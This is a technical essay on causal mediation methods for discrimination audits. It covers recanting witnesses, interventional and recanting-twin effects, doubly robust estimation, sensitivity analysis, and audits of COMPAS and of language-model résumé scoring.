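Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like income here a "recanting witness", after a witness who changes their story. A mediator is a recanting witness if a chosen path to the outcome passes through it and another path from it to the outcome is not chosen. They proved that the effect along the chosen paths then cannot be identified, even with data from every possible experiment. Their proof constructs two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect.

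Their models translate easily into lending. Income is high or low, and a neighbourhood is prosperous exactly when its resident's income is high. The lender ignores race, approves anyone with a high income or a prosperous neighbourhood, and approves half of the remaining applicants at random. There are three equally common kinds of people:

| Kind of person | World 1: income in group 0 | World 1: income in group 1 | World 2: income in group 0 | World 2: income in group 1 |
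|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | low | high | high | high |
| II | high | low | high | low |
| III | high | low | low | low |

In both worlds, two-thirds of group 0 and one-third of group 1 have high incomes, and the lender approves 83.3 percent of group 0. The effect along A → B → R → Y is the change in that approval rate when the lender still sees the income each person would have in group 0, but sees the neighbourhood they would have with their group 1 income. In World 1, everyone then has either a high income or a prosperous neighbourhood, so the lender approves everyone and the effect is +16.7 percentage points. In World 2, people of kind III have neither, so approval stays at 83.3 percent and the effect is zero.

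Linear models are an exception, which is why the previous section could calculate −9.7 for this auditor. When the score is a sum of separate terms, its average depends only on the average income along each path, not on which people have which pair of incomes. An auditor who reports −9.7 from records is therefore assuming that the model is linear.

Avin and colleagues also showed that, without hidden confounders, every identified path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving A. The auditor therefore has to give each of those arrows a single label, fair or unfair. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) turn this into a quick check in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. They make two lists of the variables that A directly affects: those that begin an unfair path to the decision, and those that begin any other path to it. If a variable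 is on both lists, the effect is not identified. The natural direct effect always passes this check because its only path has no mediator.

Whether the data can identify the effect depends on both the graph and the presumption about mixed paths. When income affects neighbourhood, as here, the effect is identified only under the sceptical presumption. In the earlier lending graph, where postcode affected income, it is identified only under the benevolent one. There, an auditor using the sceptical presumption accepts A → C → I → Ŷ but rejects A → C → Ŷ, which makes postcode a recanting witness. An auditor using the benevolent presumption rejects both paths, so postcode is not a recanting witness.

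### Hidden causes can force labels to match

Shpitser extended the criterion to graphs with hidden confounders. He groups the variables other than A into districts, where two variables share a district if a hidden common cause links them, directly or through a chain of such links. A district is recanting if arrows from A into it begin both chosen and unchosen paths. The extended criterion requires that no district be recanting. If it is met, the path-specific effect can be calculated from the records whenever the total effect can.

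Hidden family wealth, which affects both neighbourhood and the score, puts those two variables in one district. The auditor can then no longer separate A → Y from A → R, which is why the direct effect came out as −1. But an auditor who objects to both arrows still gets the correct −8.5 by averaging the scores of group 1 members at each income and leaving neighbourhood out of the calculation:

Σ E[Y | A = 1, b] P(b | A = 0) = 49.5

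A hidden confounder of income and neighbourhood would be worse for this auditor, because the arrows A → B and A → R would then need the same label. The auditor accepts one and rejects the other.

### Recording more, or asking about more paths

As the most direct remedy, Nabi and Shpitser suggest recording the hidden confounder or finding reliable measurements that stand in for it. Asking loan applicants about their parents' savings is expensive and intrusive, and it may also create a new labelling problem. If race affects family wealth, then wealth is another mediator, and it affects both neighbourhood and the score. If an auditor accepts one of the paths through wealth and rejects the other, wealth is a second recanting witness.

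Recording more variables doesn't solve the problem caused by a recanting witness like income, which the auditor has already recorded. It does help with the effect along A → R → Y alone, which is identified if the records include income. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) addresses the harder case in which the earlier mediator is hidden.

If measurement is impossible, the auditor can choose a wider set of paths whose effect is identified. Nabi and Shpitser describe a construction firm where gender may affect hiring directly, through an applicant's number of children, and through a strength test. A hidden factor affects both the number of children and the hiring decision, so the auditor cannot identify the direct effect alone but can identify the combined effect of the direct path and all paths through the number of children.

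The wider effect bounds the narrower one only if the added paths change the score in the same direction. If the firm marked women down but favoured parents, and women applicants had more children, the two effects could cancel and the firm would appear fair. When the directions agree, the effects along wider and narrower sets of paths can give useful bounds. The auditor who wanted −9.7 can treat the arrow A → B as fair and get −8.5, or as unfair and get −15.7. Because every path lowers every applicant's score, the effect the auditor wanted must lie between these two values.

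### Settling for a range

An auditor can also calculate the smallest and largest effects compatible with the records. Wu and colleagues do this by sorting people into types. If a lender's decision depends only on whether income is high or low, there are four ways it could treat an applicant: always approve, always refuse, approve only with a high income, or approve only with a low one. Hidden factors matter only because they determine an applicant's type. The method searches every mix of types that would produce the records and reports the lowest and highest effects. It works even with hidden confounders and recanting witnesses, and it gives the narrowest range that the graph and data permit.

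In the two-worlds example, an auditor who knew the lender's rule and how neighbourhood depends on income would get a range of 0 to +16.7 points. That rules out harm along the path but leaves open whether the path has any effect. Ranges that include both harm and benefit are less useful. The number of types also grows very quickly. If income, neighbourhood and score each have three levels, neighbourhood, which depends on group and income, has 3⁶ = 729 types, and the score has 3¹⁸, or about 387 million.

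Rho and colleagues remove the need to know the graph in advance. Their algorithm uses FCI to find candidate graphs, discards those that contradict subject knowledge, and samples many models that fit the data for each remaining graph. It then calculates the effect in every model and reports an interval that contains most of the results. It works for categorical data without assuming linearity. On the COMPAS data, they found that changing a defendant's age from young to old directly lowered the risk score. The algorithm also reports the average of the sampled effects, but auditors should treat it with caution because, where the data cannot distinguish between models, the average depends on how the algorithm weighted them before using the data.

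We can also put a range on the share of people each route harms, which averages alone don't determine. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) defines direct harm as the share of people for whom Y(1, M(0)) is worse than Y(0, M(0)), and indirect harm as the share for whom Y(1, M(1)) is worse than Y(1, M(0)). In the approval table, being treated as a member of group 1 lowers the approval rate in prosperous neighbourhoods from 80 to 60 percent. That drop could mean that 20 percent of people there would lose a loan and nobody would gain one, or that 40 percent would lose one and 20 percent would gain one.

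Yan and colleagues calculate limits on these shares and narrow them using recorded characteristics. They also show that people can be harmed along both routes even when the total effect harms nobody, because a gain along one route offsets each person's loss along the other. Their method doesn't solve the problems above, because it assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that cross-world independence holds. A recanting witness would therefore also make it invalid.

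### Replacing people's own values with random draws

Interventional effects avoid the cross-world assumption by changing the question. Instead of giving an applicant from group 1 the neighbourhood that they would have had in group 0, the analyst gives them one drawn at random from group 0's neighbourhoods. Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes*, explain that such effects remain identified when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome, and that they correspond to a trial someone could in principle run. For the lender, the confounder is income, and the average score is

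Σ E[Y | A = 1, b, r] P(b | A = 1) P(r | A = 0) = 48

Replacing group 0's neighbourhoods with group 1's lowers this to 42.3, so the interventional effect through neighbourhood is −5.7. This effect combines the paths A → R → Y and A → B → R → Y. Adding the direct effect of −4 gives the −9.7 that the second auditor wanted. The match is exact only because the lender's equations contain no interactions.

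In exchange, the auditor gives up claims about particular people. A random draw describes a housing lottery, so the auditor cannot use it to work out what would have happened to the applicant who complained. It can also produce an effect that no applicant experiences. Suppose race affects where renters live but not where owners live, and the lender considers neighbourhood only for owners. Race then changes nobody's score through neighbourhood. But if the draw ignores who rents, it will assign renters' neighbourhoods to owners, and the auditor will find an effect. Dolmatov and colleagues add that random-draw effects for selected paths need a further assumption, which often amounts to the mediators being unrelated. They recommend these effects for weakly associated mediators, but income and neighbourhood are more than weakly associated.

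The statistician Iván Díaz recently proposed recanting twins, which use random draws more sparingly. Most variables keep each person's own values. Where a witness would need two values at once, a random draw from its distribution (the "twin") supplies one of them. For the path A → B → R → Y, the lender would see an income drawn from group 0, while the applicant's neighbourhood would respond to their own income in group 0 or group 1. The resulting effects are identified, and an effect is zero if its path plays no role for anyone. The effects have the same sign as the natural effects if each path affects everyone in the same direction.

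Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared twin and natural effects when paths affect different people in different directions. They proved that the two effects are equal if the outcome model is linear and the two mediators do not interact in it. They then simulated nonlinear cases with 320 combinations of parameter values. In the four scenarios with a continuous second mediator, the twin and natural effects ranked the paths differently in 38 to 60 percent of combinations. Their signs differed in 8 to 28 percent of combinations for the path through the first mediator alone, and in 18 to 37 percent for the path through both mediators.

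In the two-worlds example, the twin effect along A → B → R → Y is −5.6 percentage points in both worlds, while the natural effect is +16.7 in one and zero in the other. The twin method has to give the same answer in both because it uses only the distributions that the worlds share.

Le and colleagues did not choose their parameters to match any real setting, so these rates do not predict how often an auditor would go wrong. Disagreement was more common when a person's two potential values of the first mediator were negatively correlated. For income, a positive correlation is more plausible, because most people who would earn well in one group would probably earn well in the other, but nobody can measure that correlation. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues also give a limit on how far a twin effect can be from the natural one. An auditor who uses twins to decide which path to fix first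 should calculate this limit.

### Removing arrows until the effect is identified

Zhang and colleagues define indirect discrimination as the effect along all paths through "redlining" attributes such as postcode, so the recanting witness problem arises whenever an accepted mediator such as income affects one of those attributes. According to Nabi and Shpitser, Zhang and colleagues then remove some of the paths from the protected attribute to the decision until the criterion is satisfied, and calculate the effect in the altered graph.

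Nabi and Shpitser object that this amounts to "redefining success". If the auditor believes the original graph, a calculation in a different graph no longer describes the real lender. Deleting the arrow from income to neighbourhood would remove the conflict over income, but people with low incomes would still live in poorer neighbourhoods. For uses such as predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Nabi and Shpitser would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than apply a correction that leaves discrimination in place.

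Their objection is convincing as a point about measurement, and an auditor who cannot wait can instead measure the effect over a wider set of paths or report a range of values. Both options leave the graph intact and make the loss of precision visible. Zhang, Wu and Wu later took this approach themselves when they co-authored the method that searches over types of people.

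## Estimating the effect from a sample

An identified effect is a formula about a whole population, but an auditor has only a sample. If the records held just a few yes-or-no variables, the auditor could count the applicants with each combination of values and put the observed proportions into the formula. But ten such variables make 1,024 combinations in each group, and many will have few applicants or none. Nabi and Shpitser criticize earlier work on path-specific discrimination for working directly with tables of proportions, since most practical problems have too many variables for that. The auditor therefore has to fit statistical models, and the choice of estimator depends on which models the auditor trusts.

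### One table, three estimators

Take a lender with equal numbers of applicants from group 0, the baseline, and group 1. The only mediator (M) is income, which is either high or low, and there are no confounders:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a high income | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate, high income | 80% | 70% |
| Approval rate, low income | 40% | 35% |

The lender approves 68 percent of group 0 and 52.5 percent of group 1, a gap of −15.5 percentage points. To divide the gap, the auditor needs E[Y(1, M(0))], the rate at which the lender would approve applicants with group 0's incomes if it treated them as members of group 1.

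The plug-in estimator puts two models into the mediation formula. An outcome model predicts approval from group and income, and a mediator model predicts income from group. Together they give

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 35% = 59.5%

The direct effect is 59.5 − 68 = −8.5 points. The indirect effect, measured second, is 52.5 − 59.5 = −7 points.

Weighting replaces the outcome model with group 1's actual decisions. Group 1 has fewer high earners than group 0, so the auditor counts each of its high earners 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times and each of its low earners 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times. The weighted approval rate is

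0.5 × 1.4 × 70% + 0.5 × 0.6 × 35% = 59.5%

If there are confounders (C), weighting also requires an attribute model, which predicts group membership from C. For example, if few southern applicants belong to group 1, those who do must count for more, so the auditor divides each weight by P(A = 1 | C).

The auditor can also avoid modelling income by applying group 1's approval rates to the actual incomes of group 0's members and averaging the results, which again gives 59.5 percent. If there are confounders, this estimator requires the attribute model to make group 0 representative of all applicants.

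| Estimator | Outcome model | Mediator model | Attribute model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | needed | needed | |
| Weighting | | needed | needed |
| Group 1's approval rates applied to group 0's incomes | needed | | needed |

The three estimators give identical results if the models just reproduce the observed proportions. With many variables, the models have to simplify, and the estimates then differ. An auditor who can run the lender's software knows the outcome model and should use an estimator that relies on it. An auditor who has only a record of human decisions may find applicants' incomes easier to predict than a loan officer's judgment, in which case weighting is the better choice.

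### Correcting one model with another

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, combined the three estimators into one that gives the right answer in large samples if any two of the three models are correct. The auditor doesn't need to know which two. Write μ(M, C) for the outcome model's prediction of how the lender would treat an applicant as a member of group 1, and η(C) for the plug-in average of those predictions over group 0's incomes. The estimate is the average over all applicants of

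η(C)

+ 1[A = 1] × P(M | A = 0, C) / (P(A = 1 | C) × P(M | A = 1, C)) × (Y − μ(M, C))

+ 1[A = 0] / P(A = 0 | C) × (μ(M, C) − η(C))

Here 1[A = 1] equals one for members of group 1 and zero for everyone else. The second line adds the outcome model's errors, weighted as before. The third line compares the plug-in average with the predictions for group 0's actual incomes, which exposes errors in the mediator model.

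Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts that the lender approves 60 percent of group 1's high earners instead of 70 percent. The plug-in estimate falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% = 52.5 percent, which is also group 1's actual approval rate, so the auditor would conclude that the whole gap is direct and none of it is due to income. In the combined estimator, group 1's high earners have an average residual of 10 points and a weight of 1.4. They make up half the group, so the second line adds 0.5 × 1.4 × 10 = 7 points and brings the estimate back to 59.5 percent.

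If the outcome model is right but the mediator model estimates the share of high earners in group 0 at 60 percent instead of 70, the plug-in estimate is 56 percent. The residuals now average zero. The predictions for group 0's actual incomes average 59.5 percent, so the third line adds the missing 3.5 percentage points.

When both mistakes occur together, the corrections remove most of the error but not all of it. The plug-in estimate is 50 percent, which is 9.5 points too low. The second and third lines add 6 and 2.5 points, bringing the estimate to 58.5 percent. The remaining error of one point is the product of the two models' errors, 10% × 10%.

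Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples of 600 records each. When they left an interaction between the exposure and the mediator out of the outcome model, both estimators that relied on this model were off by 0.50 on average, while the combined estimator was off by 0.004. This mistake is likely in a discrimination audit, because a lender that weighs income differently by race creates this kind of interaction.

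### Machine learning and cross-fitting

An auditor can use a flexible learner, such as a large collection of decision trees, instead of choosing the form of each model by hand. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this approach divides causal estimation into several prediction problems, but stresses that the causal assumptions still need a separate defence. For example, an auditor cannot detect a hidden confounder from a learner's accuracy, even if the learner predicts approvals perfectly.

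Flexible learners cause two difficulties. One is that they pull their predictions toward the average to avoid fitting noise, which is called regularization. This could turn an approval rate of 70 percent into a prediction of 60 percent. Double machine learning reduces the resulting error by using formulas, such as the combined estimator, in which small errors in the models largely cancel. *Unified Covariate Adjustment for Causal Inference* (Jung, Tian and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that if each model's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records, the error in the effect shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). With 10,000 records, those quantities are 0.1 and 0.01. The estimate of the effect can therefore be accurate even if the models improve fairly slowly as records are added.

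The other difficulty is overfitting. A tree deep enough to give every applicant their own prediction will reproduce each decision in its training data. All the residuals are then zero, so the correction is also zero, even though the model may be badly wrong about new applicants.

Cross-fitting prevents this by calculating each record's residual with a model trained only on other records. The auditor splits the records at random into, say, five parts, trains the models on four, and calculates the combined formula's terms for the fifth. The auditor repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the results, so every record contributes to the estimate.

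Automated learners can still drop an important confounder. The lasso, a common regression method, sets many coefficients to zero, so it may keep a variable in the outcome model but drop it from the attribute model. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) recommends refitting both models with every variable that either one selected. This refitting helped most when both initial selections were wrong. Even in conditions that suited the lasso, methods based on it did not always outperform conventional estimation.

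### Several mediators in causal order

An auditor who wants to separate income from neighbourhood needs a model for each. The lender with known equations from the earlier sections provides an example. The path A → R → Y, from race through neighbourhood to the credit score, lowers the average score by 4.5 points. The auditor can recover this with a chain of regressions that works backward from the score:

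1. Among members of group 0, regress the score on income (B) and neighbourhood (R). This gives 10 + 0.6B + 0.3R.
2. Calculate that prediction for the members of group 1, using their own incomes and neighbourhoods, and regress it on income. This gives 17.5 + 0.72B, because the average neighbourhood index in group 1 is 25 + 0.4B.
3. Average the second prediction over group 0's incomes. Their mean is 50, so the result is 53.5, which is 4.5 below the baseline of 58.

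These steps require only averages, not the full distribution of neighbourhoods, but an error in either regression carries through to the final estimate. Miles, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *On semiparametric estimation of a path-specific effect*, therefore add weighted residuals at each stage. They were studying how the choice between two HIV drugs affected patients' immune-cell counts through adherence to treatment, excluding any effect through earlier toxicity. Their combined estimator works if any one of three sets of models is correct. For K mediators in a known order, there are estimators that work if any one of K + 2 sets is correct. With a single mediator, these sets are the three pairs above.

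Computing time can also be a problem. Some estimators sum a formula over every combination of mediator values, and 30 yes-or-no mediators have more than a billion combinations. Jung and colleagues instead use chains of regressions and weights, which work for a broad class of causal formulas. In tests on three formulas with up to 100 variables to sum over, the running time of earlier methods rose steeply, while theirs did not. Their method also covers questions that involve three values of the attribute, such as what salary a Black person would receive if the employer treated them as Asian and they had the education typical of a white person. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses the method to audit résumé screening, which the next section describes.

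### Getting weights from a classifier

The weights of 1.4 and 0.6 are density ratios, which compare how common a mediator value is in group 0 and in group 1. They are hard to estimate directly when the mediators include income, address and years of experience together. Miles and colleagues and Jung and colleagues both use Bayes' rule to estimate the ratios by predicting the group from the mediators.

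Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and 700 in group 0 and 500 in group 1 are high earners. The odds that a high earner belongs to group 0 are then 700 to 500, or 1.4. For low earners, the odds are 300 to 500, or 0.6. If the groups differ in size, the auditor divides these odds by the odds for all applicants. With confounders, the auditor trains one classifier on the mediators and confounders and another on the confounders alone, then divides the odds from the first by the odds from the second.

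This works with any classifier that produces accurate probabilities. Picking the right group isn't enough, because a small difference in probability can change the weight a lot. A 99 percent probability of group 0 gives a weight of 99, while 99.9 percent gives 999. Miles and colleagues add that the two classifiers have to be compatible. For instance, if income were unrelated to group once the confounders were known, both should give the same probability, but models fitted separately may not.

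### Extreme weights

A mediator that predicts race well produces large weights, so the strongest proxies are the hardest to analyse by weighting. Suppose 30 percent of group 0 lives in a wealthy district but only five of the 1,000 applicants from group 1 do. Each of the five gets a weight of 0.3/0.005 = 60, and together they account for 30 percent of the weighted average. If the lender had decided one of their applications differently, the estimate would change by six percentage points, which is most of the direct effect in the approval table.

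The combined estimator reduces this problem but can still fail badly. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser ran simulations in which the wrong models were nearly right but gave some people tiny probabilities, as low as 5.5 × 10⁻³³. The true value they were estimating was a little over 210. When only the attribute model was wrong, the combined estimator's average error was 0.07 in samples of 200 and about 1,900 in samples of 1,000. More data increased the error because a larger sample is more likely to include someone with an enormous weight. The plug-in estimator, which doesn't use the attribute model, was off by only 0.03.

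They fixed the problem by capping the weights and using them to fit the outcome and mediator models, instead of multiplying the final residuals by them. With both changes, the average error in the larger samples was again about 0.03. Other methods choose weights that directly balance the groups' recorded characteristics, without inverting an estimated probability.

Auditors can detect much of this trouble before they report a result by listing the largest weights, checking that group 1's weighted incomes match group 0's, and comparing the estimators. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser compared estimators on a trial of job-search training for 1,801 unemployed workers. For the training's direct effect on depressive symptoms, the plug-in estimate was −0.031, the weighting estimate was +0.028 and the combined estimate was −0.041. The researchers suspected that their bell-curve model for the mediator,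 confidence in job searching, partly caused the disagreement, because only weighting depended on the model's full shape. But the weighting estimate had a standard error of 0.047, so chance alone could also explain the disagreement.

### Rare categories and too many mediators

Rare categories cause a related problem for cross-fitting. If every applicant with a certain surname falls into the held-out part, the models are fitted without any data on that name. Yu and colleagues merge the categories of such variables into larger ones to make their estimates more stable, but this loses detail. If an employer treats two names in the same merged category differently, part of the effect of names can be counted in the direct effect.

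Continuous mediators pose the opposite problem, since there may be no two applicants with the same value. Cutting income into a few bands is simple but crude, because incomes within a band can still differ between groups. Dolmatov and colleagues use quantization, which replaces a continuous distribution with a limited set of points chosen to approximate it closely.

A lender that analyses bank transactions could have as many mediators as applicants. Most methods here assume that only a few mediators matter, which is doubtful if thousands of small spending habits each shift the score slightly. Lahiry, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models*, drop that assumption. They use half of the records to estimate how the exposure affects each mediator and the other half to estimate how each mediator affects the outcome, with a correction for regularization.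 They then swap the halves and average the two estimates, which cuts the variance to exactly half that of a single split.

Their model is linear and has no interactions, so it would miss a difference in how a lender rewards the same income in the two groups. It measures a mediator's contribution by multiplying the exposure's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. For the lender with known equations, this gives −5.7 points for neighbourhood, the same as the random draws in the previous section, so it doesn't separate the two paths through neighbourhood.

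### Mediators recorded with errors

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser name measurement error as a major limitation, since their method assumes that the mediator is recorded correctly. Suppose the lender sees applicants' true incomes, but the auditor's file puts a random 10 percent of people in each group in the wrong income category. The auditor would find a direct effect of −11.0 points instead of −8.5 and an indirect effect of −4.5 instead of −7. Adjusting for misrecorded income removes only part of income's influence, and the rest looks like direct discrimination.

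Comparing estimators would not reveal this problem. All of them would converge on the same wrong figures, because their models could fit the faulty records perfectly. An auditor would need a second source, such as tax records for a subsample, to find out how often the original records are wrong.

### Confidence intervals

The combined estimator averages one term per applicant, so its standard error is the standard deviation of those terms divided by √n. For the approval table with 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −12.6 to −4.4 points for the direct effect and from −8.9 to −5.1 for the indirect effect. With 100 applicants in each group, the interval for the direct effect runs from −21.4 to +4.4, so the auditor could not rule out that the lender slightly favoured group 1.

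The bootstrap avoids this calculation. The auditor draws many new samples from the records, repeats the whole analysis on each one and measures how much the estimates vary. Dolmatov and colleagues use a Bayesian version, which gives the records random weights instead of drawing some of them more than once.

An interval of either kind covers only the luck of the sample, not the bias from a hidden confounder of income and approval.

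### How much a hidden confounder could change

Sensitivity analysis estimates how the result would change if there were such a confounder. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser specify how much people with different mediator values would still differ in outcome if their mediators were set to the same value. They then recalculate the effects for a range of such differences, without modelling the confounder itself.

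In the approval table, the hidden confounder might be savings. Let τ be the number of percentage points by which the lender would approve high earners more often than low earners if it treated them all as members of group 1 and they all had the same income. Assume that τ is the same in both groups and at both income levels. The correction then turns 59.5 into 59.5 − 0.2τ:

| τ | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
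|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6.5 | −9 |
| 0 | −8.5 | −7 |
| 10 | −10.5 | −5 |
| 35 | −15.5 | 0 |

High earners probably have more savings, which would make τ positive. In that case, the original analysis understated the direct effect. The direct effect would be zero only if τ were −42.5, which is impossible here because it would mean that, if group 1's low earners had high incomes, more than 100 percent of them would be approved. The finding of direct discrimination is therefore robust to this kind of confounding, while the estimate of the indirect effect is more sensitive to it.

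Another common method varies the correlation (ρ) between the unexplained parts of the mediator and the outcome. *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes* used it to study whether migration explains how Australian bushfires affect the supply of doctors. The estimated indirect effects, whose confidence intervals already included zero, reached zero at a ρ of about 0.10, so even weak confounding could account for them.

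### The E-value and its limits

The E-value condenses sensitivity to one number. In mediation analysis, researchers report it as the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the mediator and the outcome, beyond the recorded variables, to explain away an effect. For an effect expressed as a ratio RR, inverted if it is below one,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The direct effect in the approval table lowers the approval rate from 68 to 59.5 percent. The ratio of the two rates, inverted so that it is above 1, is 1.14, which gives an E-value of 1.55. The indirect effect lowers the rate from 59.5 to 52.5 percent and has an E-value of 1.52. Researchers usually report a second E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to no effect. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities*, a study of older German workers, reported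 an E-value of 1.92 for an indirect effect among women and 1.67 for that end of its interval.

An E-value depends mostly on the size of the effect, so small effects get small E-values however carefully the researchers measured the confounders. In a trial of a health programme for Australian adolescents, *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours* reported an E-value of only 1.29 for an indirect effect on sleep. An E-value also doesn't give the direction of the likely bias. The two E-values for the approval table are almost equal, but hidden savings would probably strengthen the direct effect and weaken the indirect one.

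For race and sex, a more serious limit is that the standard analysis assumes there are no recanting witnesses, such as family wealth when race affects it. *The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity*, a study of racial disparities in dementia, faced this problem because a gene variant linked to both inflammation and dementia was more common among its Black participants, so the researchers also estimated effects based on random draws of the mediator. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser's method allows for hidden confounders that the exposure affects, which makes it better suited to discrimination audits.

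Whichever method auditors choose, they have to judge how much confounding is plausible. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association*, a study of British adolescents, leaves out each recorded confounder in turn and uses the change in the effect to gauge how much an unrecorded one might matter. A lender's auditor could do the same with region and age. The comparison would understate the possible confounding if the lender gives much more weight to savings, which the auditor's file omits, than to anything the file records.

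## Auditing a decision record or a model

In an audit, an effect counts as direct if it bypasses the mediators that the auditor recorded, as the effect through unrecorded savings did in the earlier lending example. An auditor can therefore find a direct effect of race even if the lender's formula has no field for race. Race has no direct effect on such a formula's output given all the inputs, so the effect the auditor found must come from confounding, a badly fitted model, or a path through something that the auditor's file omits or records too coarsely.

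Let M stand for the inputs in the auditor's file and V for the rest, and assume that M does not affect V. The lender calculates the score as f(M, V). The natural direct effect is then

E[f(M(a′), V(a))] − E[f(M(a′), V(a′))]

The attribute changes only V, so this "direct" effect is the effect through V, and its size depends on which variables the auditor recorded. Berarducci and colleagues obtained direct effects of about 16 and −0.5 percentage points from the same census data by choosing different mediators and confounders. Calling such an effect unfair also requires judging V, which the auditor has not seen.

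### A race effect in a score that does not use race

Nabi and Shpitser audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race is not an input to COMPAS. They treated prior convictions as the only mediator, adjusted for demographic characteristics such as age and gender, and estimated the direct effect of race on getting a high score. The odds ratio was 2.1, so a white defendant with a 30 percent chance of a high score would have had a 47 percent chance if the defendant had been Black. Their "best guess" was that the tool is severely discriminatory, though they noted that they had neither the formula nor all of its inputs.

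Many of the inputs are missing. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) compares the COMPAS questionnaire with the public data on these defendants, supplemented with county probation records. According to the developer's documentation, the general recidivism score combines two age variables with three subscales covering criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse. The subscales use 26 questionnaire items, and the data contain four of them, all about criminal involvement.

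An effect of race through unemployment or drug use would therefore count as direct in Nabi and Shpitser's estimate. Someone might accept drug use as a reason for a higher risk score but object to the questionnaire item asking how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The odds ratio combines the effects through both. It is evidence that Black and white defendants with similar records, ages and genders get different scores, but not that COMPAS responds to race itself.

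An auditor can create a similar problem by modelling a recorded variable badly. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants got higher COMPAS scores even after it adjusted for criminal history, sex and age, but it assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. Rudin and colleagues took the lowest scores at each age, which often belonged to people with no criminal history, as the contribution of age alone. The lowest raw score fell by 0.056 a year until about age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. A straight line fitted to such a curve makes the youngest defendants' scores look too high for their age. If a larger share of the youngest defendants than of older ones are Black, the regression will attribute the excess to race.

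After subtracting the age curve, Rudin and colleagues found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race. They cannot confirm the curve because the formula is secret. Nabi and Shpitser modelled the scores with a collection of regression trees, which can fit a curve, so the missing inputs are a bigger problem for their estimate than the shape of the age curve.

### Separating qualifications from names in résumé screening

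Auditors of a language model can write its inputs themselves. Yu and colleagues built *PopResume*, a set of 60,884 synthetic résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They took each applicant's sex, race, age, state and education from a US census survey and estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey. They drew a first name based on the applicant's sex and age, and a surname based on their race. The résumés therefore preserve real relationships, such as the one between sex and experience, which researchers remove when they attach names to résumés at random. Auditors need these relationships to measure effects that pass through qualifications.

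Four language models rated each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 using the résumé as text, and four vision-language models did the same using the résumé as an image, with and without a synthetic photo of the applicant. The study covered 120 cases, one for each combination of five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and the four models used for each format.

Yu and colleagues labelled education and experience as legitimate mediators and names and addresses as proxies. The effect through each group can depend on which group switches first, so they averaged the results of the two orders. In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, being male instead of female lowered the average score by 0.88 points directly and by 0.78 points through names and addresses, but raised it by 1.63 points through education and experience. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a total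 of −0.03 points, so an auditor who compared only the total effect would have missed them.

Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without photos, although those résumés did not state sex or race. Direct and indirect effects cancelled in 6 of the 120 cases, and 53 cases had effects through both qualifications and proxies.

### Whether grouped names explain the direct effects

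Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 direct effects as evidence that the models infer sex or race from clues such as names and education and then use that inference. But a model that responds to the sex a name suggests is responding to the name. Yu and colleagues had labelled names as proxies, so they should have counted that effect as indirect.

Because of how they built the résumés, the direct effect must be zero once the exact name, state, education and experience are held constant and age is accounted for. The rules for writing a résumé without a photo use the applicant's name, state, education, experience and age, and fill in the rest from lists that depend only on things like occupation and seniority. Sex and race can therefore affect the text only through the recorded mediators.

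To avoid rare categories, Yu and colleagues used grouped values instead of exact ones in their estimates. They sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, with a threshold of 75 percent, and also by the age group the names suggest. They sorted surnames by race with a threshold of 50 percent, merged the states into four regions and reduced seven levels of education to three.

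The neutral group might contain two equally common names. Men make up 70 percent of the people with one name and 30 percent of those with the other. A model adds five points for the mostly male name. Men in the group then gain 3.5 points on average and women gain 1.5, so the auditor finds a direct effect of two points, even though the model used only the name.

Grouping is therefore a likely source of the direct effects, and estimation error is the other possible source. A first name nearly reveals an applicant's sex, so few men have female-typical names. Estimating the direct effect involves giving men the names that women have, so the estimate depends on how the model scores those few men. An error in estimating their scores tends to move the direct effect and the effect through names in opposite directions. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's text scores for accountants show this pattern. The estimated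 direct effect of being male was +5.25 points and the effect through names and addresses was −6.21, while the total effect was +1.08.

Yu and colleagues could test the grouping explanation by repeating the analysis with finer categories. They could also replace the language model with a simple rule that scores only names, so that the true direct effect is zero, and compare the estimate with zero. They leave validation with planted biases of this kind to future work.

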